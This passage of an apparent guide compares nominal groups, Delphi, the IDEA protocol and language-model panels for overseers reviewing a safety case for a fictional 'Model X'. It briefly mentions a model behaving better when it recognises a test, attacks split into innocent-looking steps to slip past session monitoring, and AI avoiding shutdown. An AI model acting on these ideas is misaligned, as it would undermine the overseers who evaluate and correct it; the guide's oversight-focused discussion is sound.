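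A panel could avoid most of this by keeping the first round sealed. All panellists would answer every question within two or three days, before the facilitator opened the website for a few days of live revision, without flags. Before she closes it, everyone should read the latest arguments and privately confirm or change their estimates. Otherwise the last person to log in will have seen reasons that the others had no chance to consider.

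## Running a nominal group, and how it compares with Delphi

After three rounds, the panellists in the Delphi example still disagreed about whether Model X's safeguards monitor whole sessions, and they could not ask one another what they knew. A nominal group brings panellists together, in a room or on a video call, so that they can question one another. The facilitator still decides who speaks and when, and the final votes remain private.

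### The steps, with an example

Five overseers each send one person to a meeting about the developer's safety case for Model X. Two come from state institutes, and the others from a regulator, an audit firm and an independent evaluator. All five have read the safety case and the evidence pack. The facilitator puts one question on the screen: "In what ways could this safety case be wrong?"

Everyone writes down answers in silence for about ten minutes, so people who need time to think have as much time as quick talkers.

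The facilitator then goes round the table, and each panellist reads out one point. The facilitator writes it on the screen in that person's own words, and nobody comments. The turns continue until nobody has anything left to add. A panellist can pass and rejoin later, and can add points that occur to her while listening. Taking one point at a time prevents the institute that ran the tests from reading out all eight of its points before the regulator has spoken.

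Next the panel clarifies the list. A panellist may ask whether "monitoring" includes customers who reach the model through a cloud company, but she may not say that such a gap would hardly matter. The facilitator has to enforce this, because even slight negativity can significantly influence the final vote, according to *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987). The panel can also merge duplicates if the people who proposed them agree that they mean the same thing.

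Finally, each panellist privately picks the three points that worry her most and scores them 3, 2 and 1, with 3 for the most worrying. Only the facilitator sees the individual scores, and the panel sees the totals.

| Way the safety case could be wrong | Institute 1 | Institute 2 | Regulator | Auditor | Evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers split an attack into innocent-looking steps | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
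| Monitoring misses customers who come through a cloud company | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| The model behaves better when it recognises a test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Testers set too small a token budget | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The developer announced its shutdown drill in advance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Thieves steal the weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order of the top two items depends on the scoring rule. Split attacks win by 10 points to 9, but three panellists ranked the gap in monitoring first and only one ranked split attacks first. The wording of the list matters too. If the panel had left split attacks as two similar items, panellists might have divided the 10 points between them, and the monitoring gap would have come first.

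A low total can hide a serious problem. The evaluator may have spent months studying how models behave under test, yet the item she ranked first received only 4 points. Nominal groups began as a way to plan programmes, where dropping the least popular ideas does little harm. A safety panel would do better to examine every item that any panellist ranked first.

The panellists also need a shared criterion for ranking, or one might choose the most likely flaw and another the most damaging. The facilitator can ask them to rank the points by how much each would change their view of the model if it were true, and then ask for a private probability that it is true. Some points, such as whether the monitoring covers cloud customers, don't need a probability because the developer's staff can answer them that afternoon. For these points, the ranking only decides which to check first.

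### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose only the auditor knew about the cloud customers. In an ordinary discussion the others might never hear of them. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others, the chance that it comes up when *k* people know it is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each panellist independently mentions a fact they know with probability *p* = 0.3, a fact known to all five comes up 83% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. This gap arises even if nobody is secretive or timid.

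Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested how groups handle such facts. Groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the rest of the information was neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person, so the four together still had all the information.

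Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split information. Discussion seldom corrected the mistake, even though the students knew that other members might have information they lacked. In the split groups whose information favoured B, support for A fell from 25% of members before the discussion to 20% afterwards, while support for B rose from 61% to 75%.

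Across the experiment, 47 groups had one candidate with the most initial support, and 43 of them chose that candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected groups with split information to do better if their members began by disagreeing about B and C, because disagreement might lead them to exchange more facts. These groups chose A no more often. All seven groups with split information that chose A included at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

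Stasser and Titus give two reasons for these results. A fact that more people know has more chances to come up, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Students in the split groups wrote down more of the winner's good points from memory after the discussion than before it. They did not recall significantly more of his bad points, although other members could have told them about these.

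The students argued from memory because they had to hand back the descriptions before they talked. Overseers would have the documents in front of them, which should help. But an evaluator who depends on the developer for access may have a great deal to lose by mentioning a fact, unlike a student discussing an imaginary candidate.

A later meta-analysis of 45 results from 20 publications confirmed that groups discuss more of what everyone knows than of what one person knows, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had expected. It was smaller still when groups had few options or less than 30 minutes to talk. A panel that spends an afternoon on thirty possible flaws meets neither condition, so its difference may be larger. However, comparing separate studies gives weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the time.

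In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time discussing information that all members had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### How much the procedure can cure

If the auditor writes "monitoring misses cloud customers" during the silent stage and the facilitator keeps going round until every list is empty, the point reaches the screen. She doesn't have to find a gap in the conversation or speak before someone steers the discussion elsewhere. There is some support for the silent stage. According to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog article that draws on a 2004 review, people mention more of what only they know if they were told to recall relevant information before the meeting.

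The evidence for listing in turn is less direct, since Stasser and Titus studied ordinary discussion and did not test a nominal group as a remedy. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Information sampling and group decision making* that groups using a structured advocacy procedure discussed more of both shared and unshared information than groups in free discussion. If listing in turn has the same effect, the auditor's fact would come up more often, but so would what the others already know.

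A facilitator should also ask overseers for specific observations and their sources, and should ask anyone who writes "the safeguards are weak" to give a reason. If Stasser and Titus's students had listed facts, all eight of A's good points would have appeared on the screen together, perhaps for the first time, whereas listing conclusions would have filled it with "B is the best candidate".

No procedure will bring out everything the panellists know. A panellist can't read out a test result that her agreement with the developer forbids her to disclose. She may not realise that she is the only person who knows something, and she won't write it down if she thinks it unimportant. Even when a point is on the screen, the others may not believe it. Unlike a Delphi, a nominal group shows them who is speaking, so a junior analyst from a small institute may get less attention than METR would for the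 same observation. The facilitator could collect the points on unsigned cards and read them out herself, but in a group of five most people would guess who wrote each one.

It may also matter whether the panellists know one another. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the right suspect in a case. Groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed when everyone had all the evidence. When crucial clues were split among the members, groups that included people who knew each other were the most likely to succeed, because they pooled what they knew while strangers tended only to combine their opinions. Panels of overseers resemble the groups with split clues, so it might be worth paying for a dinner the night before to let panellists get to know one another.

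### Ideas and satisfaction

Van de Ven and Delbecq compared their technique with Delphi and ordinary meetings in 1974. They asked people to produce a job description for dormitory counsellors, a task with no single right answer. Nominal groups and Delphi groups produced more ideas than ordinary meetings, and members of nominal groups were clearly the most satisfied.

Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, a report for the US defence department, objects that neither the number of ideas nor the members' satisfaction has much to do with the quality of a group's judgment. The objection is sound for probability estimates. It has less force when the task is to find flaws in a safety case, because the panel won't check a flaw that nobody lists. Clarifying thirty points, half of them trivial, takes some minutes, but missing a single flaw might be far worse. Seaver grants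 that satisfaction could be important in practice, and overseers who felt heard by the others may be readier to sign a joint verdict.

### Comparisons of accuracy

In a 1973 experiment that Seaver describes, Gustafson and colleagues asked people to judge from someone's height how many times more likely that person was to be one sex than the other. Some groups averaged separate judgments, some used Delphi, and some discussed the question and then judged privately. Nominal groups did the same as this last kind, but also wrote down private judgments before the discussion. The nominal groups came closest to the true ratios, and the Delphi groups were furthest off. Since the first private judgment was the only difference between the nominal and discussion groups, this is some evidence that it helps.

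Gregory Fischer, who ran a similar experiment, thought the result owed much to how Gustafson's team had measured error. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a ratio of 100 to 1 means a probability of 99.0%, and a ratio of 50 to 1 means 98.0%. An answer of 50 when the truth is 100 is wrong by 50 on the ratio scale but by only one percentage point on the probability scale. The gap between answers of 1 and 2 is only 1 on the ratio scale but 17 points on the probability scale. A few extreme heights could therefore decide which method looked best when error was measured on the ratio scale.

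For overseers, there is also a case against the objection. When a panel estimates the probability of a rare catastrophe, 0.1% and 1% are less than a percentage point apart, but a government would be unlikely to treat them as the same answer. Ratios may well be the better scale for such questions, provided that a few very large ones don't dominate the average.

Fischer found virtually no difference between the methods. His subjects estimated the probability that a new student's grades would fall in each of four bands, given the student's sex, school grades and test scores. In a third experiment, on general-knowledge questions, nominal groups did best, but Seaver considered the differences too small to justify a preference.

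Seaver then ran his own experiment with ten groups of four, mostly graduate students and their friends. Each group answered 20 two-choice questions under each of five procedures, giving a probability for every answer. He scored these probabilities with a rule that gives 1 for complete confidence in the right answer and 0.5 for always answering 50%.

| Stage or procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
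| One person's answers before any contact | 0.494 |
| Average of four people's answers before any contact | 0.562 |
| Average after Delphi | 0.573 |
| Average after stating reasons in turn, without discussion | 0.565 |
| Average after a nominal group | 0.599 |
| Average after discussion to consensus | 0.572 |

The typical individual did slightly worse than if she had answered 50% every time. Averaging raised the score by 0.068, more than any procedure added afterwards. The nominal groups' lead was not statistically significant. Contact of any kind also made the groups more confident, raising the average probability on the correct answer from 55% to 61%, but their calibration got worse, so a panel could not judge the meeting's success by its members' confidence alone.

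Rowe and Wright call the overall evidence comparing Delphi with nominal groups equivocal. They count two studies in which nominal groups were more accurate, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. But one of the two favouring nominal groups, by Van de Ven and Delbecq, measured ideas and satisfaction, not accuracy, so the evidence on accuracy is even closer.

### An experiment with meetings, Delphi and markets

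Graefe and Armstrong (2010) ran the most complete comparison, *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, mostly of four to six people. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose final value depends on the answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. In this study, each contract's payout in play money equaled the correct percentage.

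Every group answered the same ten questions about percentages. For example, one question gave the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 1900 (4.1%) and asked for the share in 2000. The Delphi groups worked at separate computers for two rounds and saw one another's estimates and comments. The nominal groups estimated alone, discussed, agreed on an answer and then estimated alone again. They did not list points in turn, so the experiment shows little about that step. Agreeing on an answer may have made the final estimates less private, because each member had just helped to choose a number.

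| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Gain over averaging members' private first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | not measured |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two of the ten questions and no different on the other eight. Nominal groups were significantly more accurate than meetings on one question and less accurate on another. Markets were significantly less accurate than meetings on three questions and more accurate on none. Eight specialists consulted beforehand had expected markets to come second, ahead of nominal groups. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than a plain average of the members' first estimates, by about half a percentage point.

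One question, about overweight children, accounted for about three fifths of the lead that Delphi and nominal groups had over meetings. On the other nine questions, Delphi and nominal groups each led meetings by less than one point. With 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it gives little reason to expect a large one.

Accuracy changed more in the nominal groups than in the Delphi groups. On a question about motor vehicle production, discussion made the nominal groups 8.8 points more accurate than the average of their first estimates. On a question about households with a computer, it made them 5.0 points less accurate. The Delphi groups gained 3.6 points on the first question and lost 2.1 on the second. Across all ten questions, the average size of the change in error was 2.5 points for the nominal groups and 1.4 for the Delphi groups. Talking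 face to face seems to have had a larger effect than Delphi, whether it corrected a group or misled it.

Students liked the nominal groups best on seven of eight measures, including cooperation and satisfaction, and found the markets hardest to use. The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but were also the most confident in their answers, while members of ordinary meetings were the least confident. Graefe and Armstrong point out that disagreement can be useful because it alerts decision-makers to uncertainty. They also thought their experiment had favored the meetings, since the student groups had no bosses.

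### Why almanac questions can't show what discussion is for

When panelists know roughly the same things, their errors come mostly from hazy memory and bad guesses. Averaging their estimates removes much of this error, and discussion adds little. Discussion can add more when one panelist knows a fact that the others don't.

Suppose 20% of malicious requests to Model X get past its safeguards because nobody monitors the cloud customers. Four panellists know only the published tests, and each estimates 2%. The fifth, an auditor who knows about the gap, estimates 22%. The average is 6%, which gives her estimate a fifth of the weight, and the median is 2% whatever she estimates. If she explains the gap and the others check it, all five can move close to 20%. No formula applied to the first estimates could do this, because the estimates don't show which panellist has the extra information.

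None of the accuracy experiments tested groups whose members held different information. Gustafson's subjects all had ordinary experience of tall and short people, Fischer's all received the same details about each student, and the others used general-knowledge questions. Graefe and Armstrong deliberately chose questions on which no member would have special information, and they expected structured methods to do substantially better where members could tell one another something new. Stasser and Titus split the information among members but compared only groups in ordinary discussion. Greitemeyer and colleagues compared a structured procedure, advocacy, with free discussion, also with divided information. Overseers would need the same kind of comparison for Delphi and nominal groups, with a numerical estimate at the end.

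Such a test would not necessarily favour nominal groups. In a Delphi with full rationales, the auditor can write her fact down, and the panel reads it without knowing whether it came from a large institute or a small firm. But she can't easily answer a follow-up question within a minute. In a meeting she can, though a louder member can also dismiss her. Rowe and Wright suspect that discussion may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members, which would help the auditor only if she is one of them.

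### Which task suits which procedure

A nominal group is better than Delphi for listing the ways a safety case could fail. The aim is to collect scattered facts rather than agree on a number, and members can clarify each point immediately. If the overseers can't meet, Delphi's opening stage, in which panellists name the issues in writing, is a reasonable substitute, though it takes days rather than about two hours.

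For numerical estimates, the evidence on accuracy gives no good reason to prefer either method. Delphi's practical advantages are that it needs no travel, can include people in distant time zones, and hides who gave which figure, at least formally. These advantages matter more when one overseer depends on another for access or money. Delphi is the more natural choice for estimating how many of 50 runs a model will complete, but a panel whose members hold very different evidence has more reason to talk before making final estimates.

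Prediction markets suit questions that can be settled soon, such as a test result due within weeks, and need participants willing to learn to trade. Prices also don't show the reasons behind trades. If the auditor bought contracts because she knew about the cloud customers, the others would see the price rise without knowing why. Traders in a contract on a catastrophe within the next ten years could wait a decade to be paid, and the catastrophe itself might prevent payment.

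Overseers can also run a nominal group before a Delphi, so that the list of possible flaws shapes the numerical questions. However, each panellist will then have heard what worries the others before she gives her first sealed estimate, which may influence it. The facilitator can reduce this influence by keeping probabilities off the list and showing the flaws in random order. She should also withhold the ranking until the first estimates are in, since panellists who see "split attacks" at the top with 10 points beside it will know what the panel thinks.

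## Running the IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol puts a facilitated discussion between two private estimates. Panellists can question one another, which a Delphi does not allow, and the protocol is meant for estimating numbers, whereas the nominal group was designed more for making lists. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it. The guide is for conservation scientists with small budgets, so everything after an opening group call can take place by email. It allows two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the estimates and discussion.

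### The steps, with an example

The facilitator starts with a group call to explain the procedure and check that everyone understands the questions. After that, panellists may not talk to each other about the questions until the discussion, although the guide encourages them to consult anyone else. Overseers would need a stricter rule, because two panellists who phone the same researcher are likely to come back with the same opinion, and a panellist who consults her director may return with the institute's position.

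Each panellist then investigates alone and privately sends in a lowest, highest and best estimate, with reasons. The guide advises facilitators to hold back past data and trends until the discussion so that panellists don't anchor on them. A panel judging an unreleased model needs the individual test results from the start, but the facilitator could keep averages and trend lines for later.

For every question, the facilitator charts each panellist's best estimate and range under a code name the panellist chose, adds the group's average, and sends out the chart with everyone's reasons. Suppose seven panellists answer the question from the Delphi example, estimating in how many of 50 runs Model X will complete the whole Zero Energy attack with its safeguards on.

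| Code name | First estimate (range) | Second estimate (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1 (0–4) | 5 (1–12) |
| Kite | 3 (1–8) | 8 (2–18) |
| Teal | 4 (1–10) | 8 (2–20) |
| Wren | 6 (2–15) | 10 (3–22) |
| Finch | 9 (3–20) | 12 (4–25) |
| Swift | 28 (10–40) | 18 (6–35) |
| Crane | 35 (25–45) | 30 (18–42) |
| Average | 12.3 (6–20) | 13 (5–25) |

The facilitator starts with the widest gap between estimates and asks what could make the number as high as 35. One panellist says that attackers can split an attack into innocent-looking steps, and another answers that the safeguards monitor whole sessions. Someone asks what counts as a session. A witness from the developer explains that monitoring restarts with each new session, and the panellist whose institute will run the test adds that a run usually spans several sessions. She has revealed where she works, but not which estimate is hers. The Delphi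 panel had not settled the question about monitoring after three rounds.

Everyone then estimates again in private. The five panellists who gave low estimates raise them, because the monitoring is weaker than they had assumed. Swift, who had not known there was any monitoring, gives a lower estimate than before. Crane changes their estimate a little, and nobody presses Crane to change it further.

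The guide's method is to average the lows, the best estimates and the highs separately. Here the discussion barely changed the average best estimate, but it widened the average range from 6–20 to 5–25, since the panellists who were confident of a tiny number now have a reason to doubt it. Under the guide, facilitators also publish each panellist's second estimate beside the average, so a government would see the 5 and the 30 as well as the 13.

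### What the discussion is for

Much of the discussion's value may come from finding out that people have read a question differently. Participants in the Great Barrier Reef study estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count on average in a two-minute tow along a particular reef. In one group, all but one of the best estimates were 0.5 or lower, and the exception was so large that it raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. A participant in the study said during the discussion that 60 had been a mistake and changed it to 0.6.

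A median would have limited the effect of that outlier without any discussion. But it would not help if half the panel had misread the question. A facilitator also can't always tell from the numbers whether an outlying estimate is a mistake or comes from the only person who understands the problem.

Panellists also use the discussion to share evidence and test each other's reasons. The facilitator asks what could push the answer up and what could push it down, which makes people consider how they might be wrong. She needs to ask both questions, or the panel will hear mostly why the majority is right.

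Agreement is not a goal, because people who have to agree may give up a view without changing their minds. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) lists forced consensus among the group biases of conventional methods. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to rank emerging issues, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to avoid peer pressure. Averaging also makes the result repeatable, since anyone with the seven estimates above will get 13, whereas two committees given the same seven opinions might settle on different numbers.

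Hemming and colleagues criticise the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for advising groups to reach consensus with little guidance on how. The advice is understandable, because a common position is harder for a government to dismiss. Overseers can seek a common position on the verdict after the panel has finished its estimates.

IDEA does not keep panellists fully anonymous. Anyone who defends an estimate of 35 more or less reveals that they gave it, so someone who wants to stay hidden may keep a good argument to themselves. The private second estimate protects panellists from having to give in, but it can't bring out arguments that nobody made. The facilitator could ask the whole panel to make the best case for 35, and then the best case for 1, so that Crane and Heron don't have to argue alone.

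### The forecasting tournament

IDEA's developers refined it in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. Five university-based teams forecast hundreds of events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Over four years, 150 people took part in the IDEA groups, which typically had ten members, and together answered 155 questions.

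The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2.

*The Intelligence Game* (Wintle, Mascaro and colleagues, 2012) reports that in the first year, participants who revised their estimates scored 23% better in the second round than in the first. That is about what they would gain by saying 65% instead of 60% about events that then happen. The Australian groups beat the baseline, a plain average of analysts' estimates, by 51%, the American groups by 10%, and the team's prediction market by 47%. Wintle and colleagues suspect that the Australians did better than the Americans because their groups were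 more diverse, but the Australians also answered different questions, which the researchers had matched to the American ones.

In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) likewise report that IDEA performed well against a plain average and a prediction market. They add that some results were not statistically significant and that the study may have been too small to detect some important effects.

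Comparing a group with its average member would be a weak test here, because on a squared-error measure like the Brier score, the average of the members' forecasts can never score worse than the members do on average. The baseline and the market were more demanding comparisons.

Over the four years, about three quarters of the accuracy scores and two thirds of the calibration scores improved in the second round. Participants also gave narrower ranges after the discussion. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, found very little sign that people with narrower ranges were more accurate or better calibrated. Those who posted more comments and shared or read more sources had better accuracy scores, but their ranges were not reliably narrower. The researchers suspect that seeing other people's ranges made participants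 more confident. If so, a narrower final range isn't good evidence that a panel of overseers has learned something.

Discussion could also make panellists' errors more alike, which would reduce the benefit of averaging. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which uses data on geopolitical events, reports that panellists lost relatively little independence and that better group accuracy made up for the loss.

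### The reef study

In the reef study, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 quantities, including water temperature, wind speed and the commercial catch of coral trout. The researchers could score only 13, because the officials who counted stranded turtles changed their methods partway through. The table gives error scores, which measure by what factor the estimates were too high or too low after the researchers put all the questions on a common scale.

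| | Round 1 error | Round 2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Typical group | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Average of all 58 who finished | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging helped more than discussion did. It lowered the first-round error by 0.010, and the second round lowered the groups' error by another 0.005. The typical group's first average was better than the typical individual's second estimate.

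In the first round, the 80% ranges of both individuals and groups typically contained the true value 69% of the time. In the second round, the groups' figure rose to 77%, or one more answer out of 13. Of the 45 people who changed their ranges, 25 became better calibrated and 8 worse. The ranges did not narrow on average, so this panel, unlike the one in the tournament, did not become more confident.

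The typical participant revised only three of 13 best estimates in the second round and moved closer to the truth on two thirds of those. The groups' averages moved closer only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, though the gains were larger than the losses. Six of the eight groups improved overall. If each group were equally likely to get better or worse, six or more would improve about 14% of the time.

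When the researchers included the first estimates of the 18 people who had left, the groups' results became slightly worse. They recommend excluding such estimates, partly because nobody has had a chance to clear up those people's misunderstandings. Excluding them makes sense when people leave because they are busy, as most did here, but not if a safety panel is losing its dissenters.

### Predicting which research will replicate

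The repliCATS project comes closer to what overseers do, because its participants judged whether other people's evidence supported a claim. They read published research in the social and behavioural sciences and estimated the probability that a claim would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same result. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people judged 25 claims and classified 84% correctly.

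The 84% success rate is 21 correct answers on 25 claims, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 64% to 95%. It also does not measure calibration, because a forecast of 51% for a claim that replicates counts the same as a forecast of 99%. A single success rate cannot show how much the discussion contributed, so the tournament and the reef study are more informative on that question.

*Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, a later paper by IDEA's developers, proposes a similar approach for academic journals. Reviewing a safety case resembles peer review, except that the AI developer controls much of the evidence and a wrong decision could do far more damage.

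### Rival explanations

Neither the tournament nor the reef study had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, as the researchers point out. The second estimates may have been better simply because people had thought about the questions again. In some Delphi experiments, groups that answered again without feedback did as well as those that received it.

News can also arrive between rounds. While the reef panel was discussing its estimates, the media began to report widespread coral bleaching, and participants typically raised their estimates for the question on bleaching. Similarly, a model's developer might publish new test results halfway through a panel's work. The 23% gain in the tournament was only among people who revised their estimates, and they may have had the most to correct.

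None of these studies concerned AI safety verdicts. Their questions had answers within months or had already been tested, and participants had little reason to mislead one another. Hanea and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their findings hold where group members want status or guard information. That would be the case with an evaluator whose contract limits what she can say, or an institute that wants to be the leading authority on a model.

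### A long argument about AI that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggests that there are limits to what discussion can achieve on the largest questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

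The results, published in 2023, showed little convergence. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. This was not an IDEA panel, and many participants contributed little, so it does not show that a well-run discussion would fail. But the participants had months to explain themselves, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

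The institute then ran a smaller study, published in 2024, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would discover that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one point.

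By 2025, some of the first tournament's short-term questions had answers. The experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the long term. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Panel members' records on short-term questions may therefore be little help in deciding which of them to trust on extinction.

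With a gap this wide, the choice of panellists can matter more than the protocol. If nine of twelve panellists say 20% and three say 0.12%, the average is 15%. If three say 20% and nine say 0.12%, it is 5%. Discussion may still help the panel estimate how often Model X will complete the Zero Energy attack, because panellists can explain facts about the test to one another. Discussion is much less likely to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, so the facilitator should plan to report two camps.

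### Where facilitators go wrong

A reviewer can later find many of the facilitator's mistakes if the facilitator has kept the original forms, the charts as sent and a dated log of the discussion.

| Fault | Possible sign in the record |
|---|---|
| She left a question ambiguous | First estimates fall into separate clusters, and the reasons describe different events |
| She corrected an odd answer without asking | The figures in her chart differ from those on the panellist's form |
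| She mixed up panellists between rounds | A code name appears in only one round, or its estimate jumps without a reason |
| She argued for a view | Estimates move towards a number that she mentioned first |
| She pressed for agreement | The estimates draw together, but the second set of reasons contains no new facts |
| She let the discussion lapse | A few people wrote all the comments, and most second estimates repeat the first |

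These signs don't prove a fault, because estimates may also converge when someone produces a decisive document. The reviewer should look for that document in the log. Even careful preparation can miss problems. The agencies that collected the reef data had checked the questions, but two of the 14 were still ambiguous, and the facilitator had to clarify them between rounds.

Software and haste can both cause errors. In *IDEAcology*, a paper describing a website for running IDEA, Courtney Jones, Geange and colleagues (2023) warn that some survey tools give each person a new anonymous identity at every stage, so the facilitator may match one person's first estimate with another's second. In a workshop, she may have only a 15-minute coffee break to turn the first estimates into charts. Rehearsing with made-up answers, some deliberately wrong, would show whether her charts can handle percentages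 entered instead of proportions or a lowest estimate above the highest.

Discussion by email can be stifled, according to Courtney Jones and colleagues. In the reef study, the facilitator collected comments for ten days and sent each group a daily compilation, so participants could not answer one another directly. A video call is quicker, but louder panellists can dominate it. A panel overseeing AI could hold a call and then leave a written discussion open for a day, so that people who didn't get a chance to speak can add their evidence before the second estimate.

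## Using language models as panellists

A three-round Delphi with human experts usually takes three to four months, which is too slow for most model releases, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. Language models can answer the same questions in minutes, as often as the facilitator likes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk proposed using simulated experts to replace or supplement human ones. The evidence so far supports supplementing human experts much more strongly than replacing them.

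### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran Delphi studies in which a language model played every part. They gave the model five personas, or written descriptions of experts to imitate. For cyber risk these were a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The model also acted as mediator, writing the anonymous feedback between the two rounds. The researchers then took the average or median of the final estimates. Repeating SaferAI's larger study this way took 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

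The true chance that a ransomware attack succeeds is unknown, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on known quantities. They took the success rates of AI agents (models together with the software that lets them act) on three hacking benchmarks, hid one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the visible rates would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Two models with published weights, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial ones.

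These tests used only one round, so they don't show whether the mediator's feedback helps. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results. When the researchers asked the models for scores on Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, without showing them any other agents' scores, the errors were about three to four times larger.

The estimates became nearly useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks. The correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on another benchmark, CyberGym. It can turn negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so a panel that guesses near that average will guess low when the hidden score is high. Restoring the agents' identities brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The models were mainly using what they knew about which AI systems are stronger.

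That knowledge can help an overseer judge how a new model compares with its rivals. It helps less if the new model is better than all of them, which is the case that worries overseers most. On CyberGym, the panel's largest error was for a hidden agent that had outperformed every agent the panel could see.

The panellists' ranges were also poor, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals.

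### Agreement with human panels

In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of human experts had estimated how much a language model would help criminals create malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The agreement with group A doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate, because its estimates must have differed from group B's by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which group was right. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human group.

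One of the pilot's tasks shows how a briefing can mislead a simulated panel. The human experts pointed out that the fastest human team's time made the task look harder than it was. They estimated that criminals with a model that could solve the task had a 30–39% chance of success, while the simulated panels estimated 51–61%, perhaps because they took the team's time at face value.

In SaferAI's larger study, the simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities but not for numbers of attackers and attacks. The table gives the final medians for the most capable AI system.

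| Quantity | Baseline without AI | Nine human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

A risk model multiplies these two quantities, giving roughly 12,000 attempts for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, so the choice of language model changes the estimated harm almost 19-fold. The rationales don't explain the gap, because both simulated panels named the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but gave very different estimates.

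Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave about half the human median. For 2300, the medians of the two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

In all three comparisons, people and models agreed most closely near known baselines and least for distant or extreme cases. Some of the agreement may therefore come from both staying close to the same supplied number.

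### An ambiguous question about ransoms

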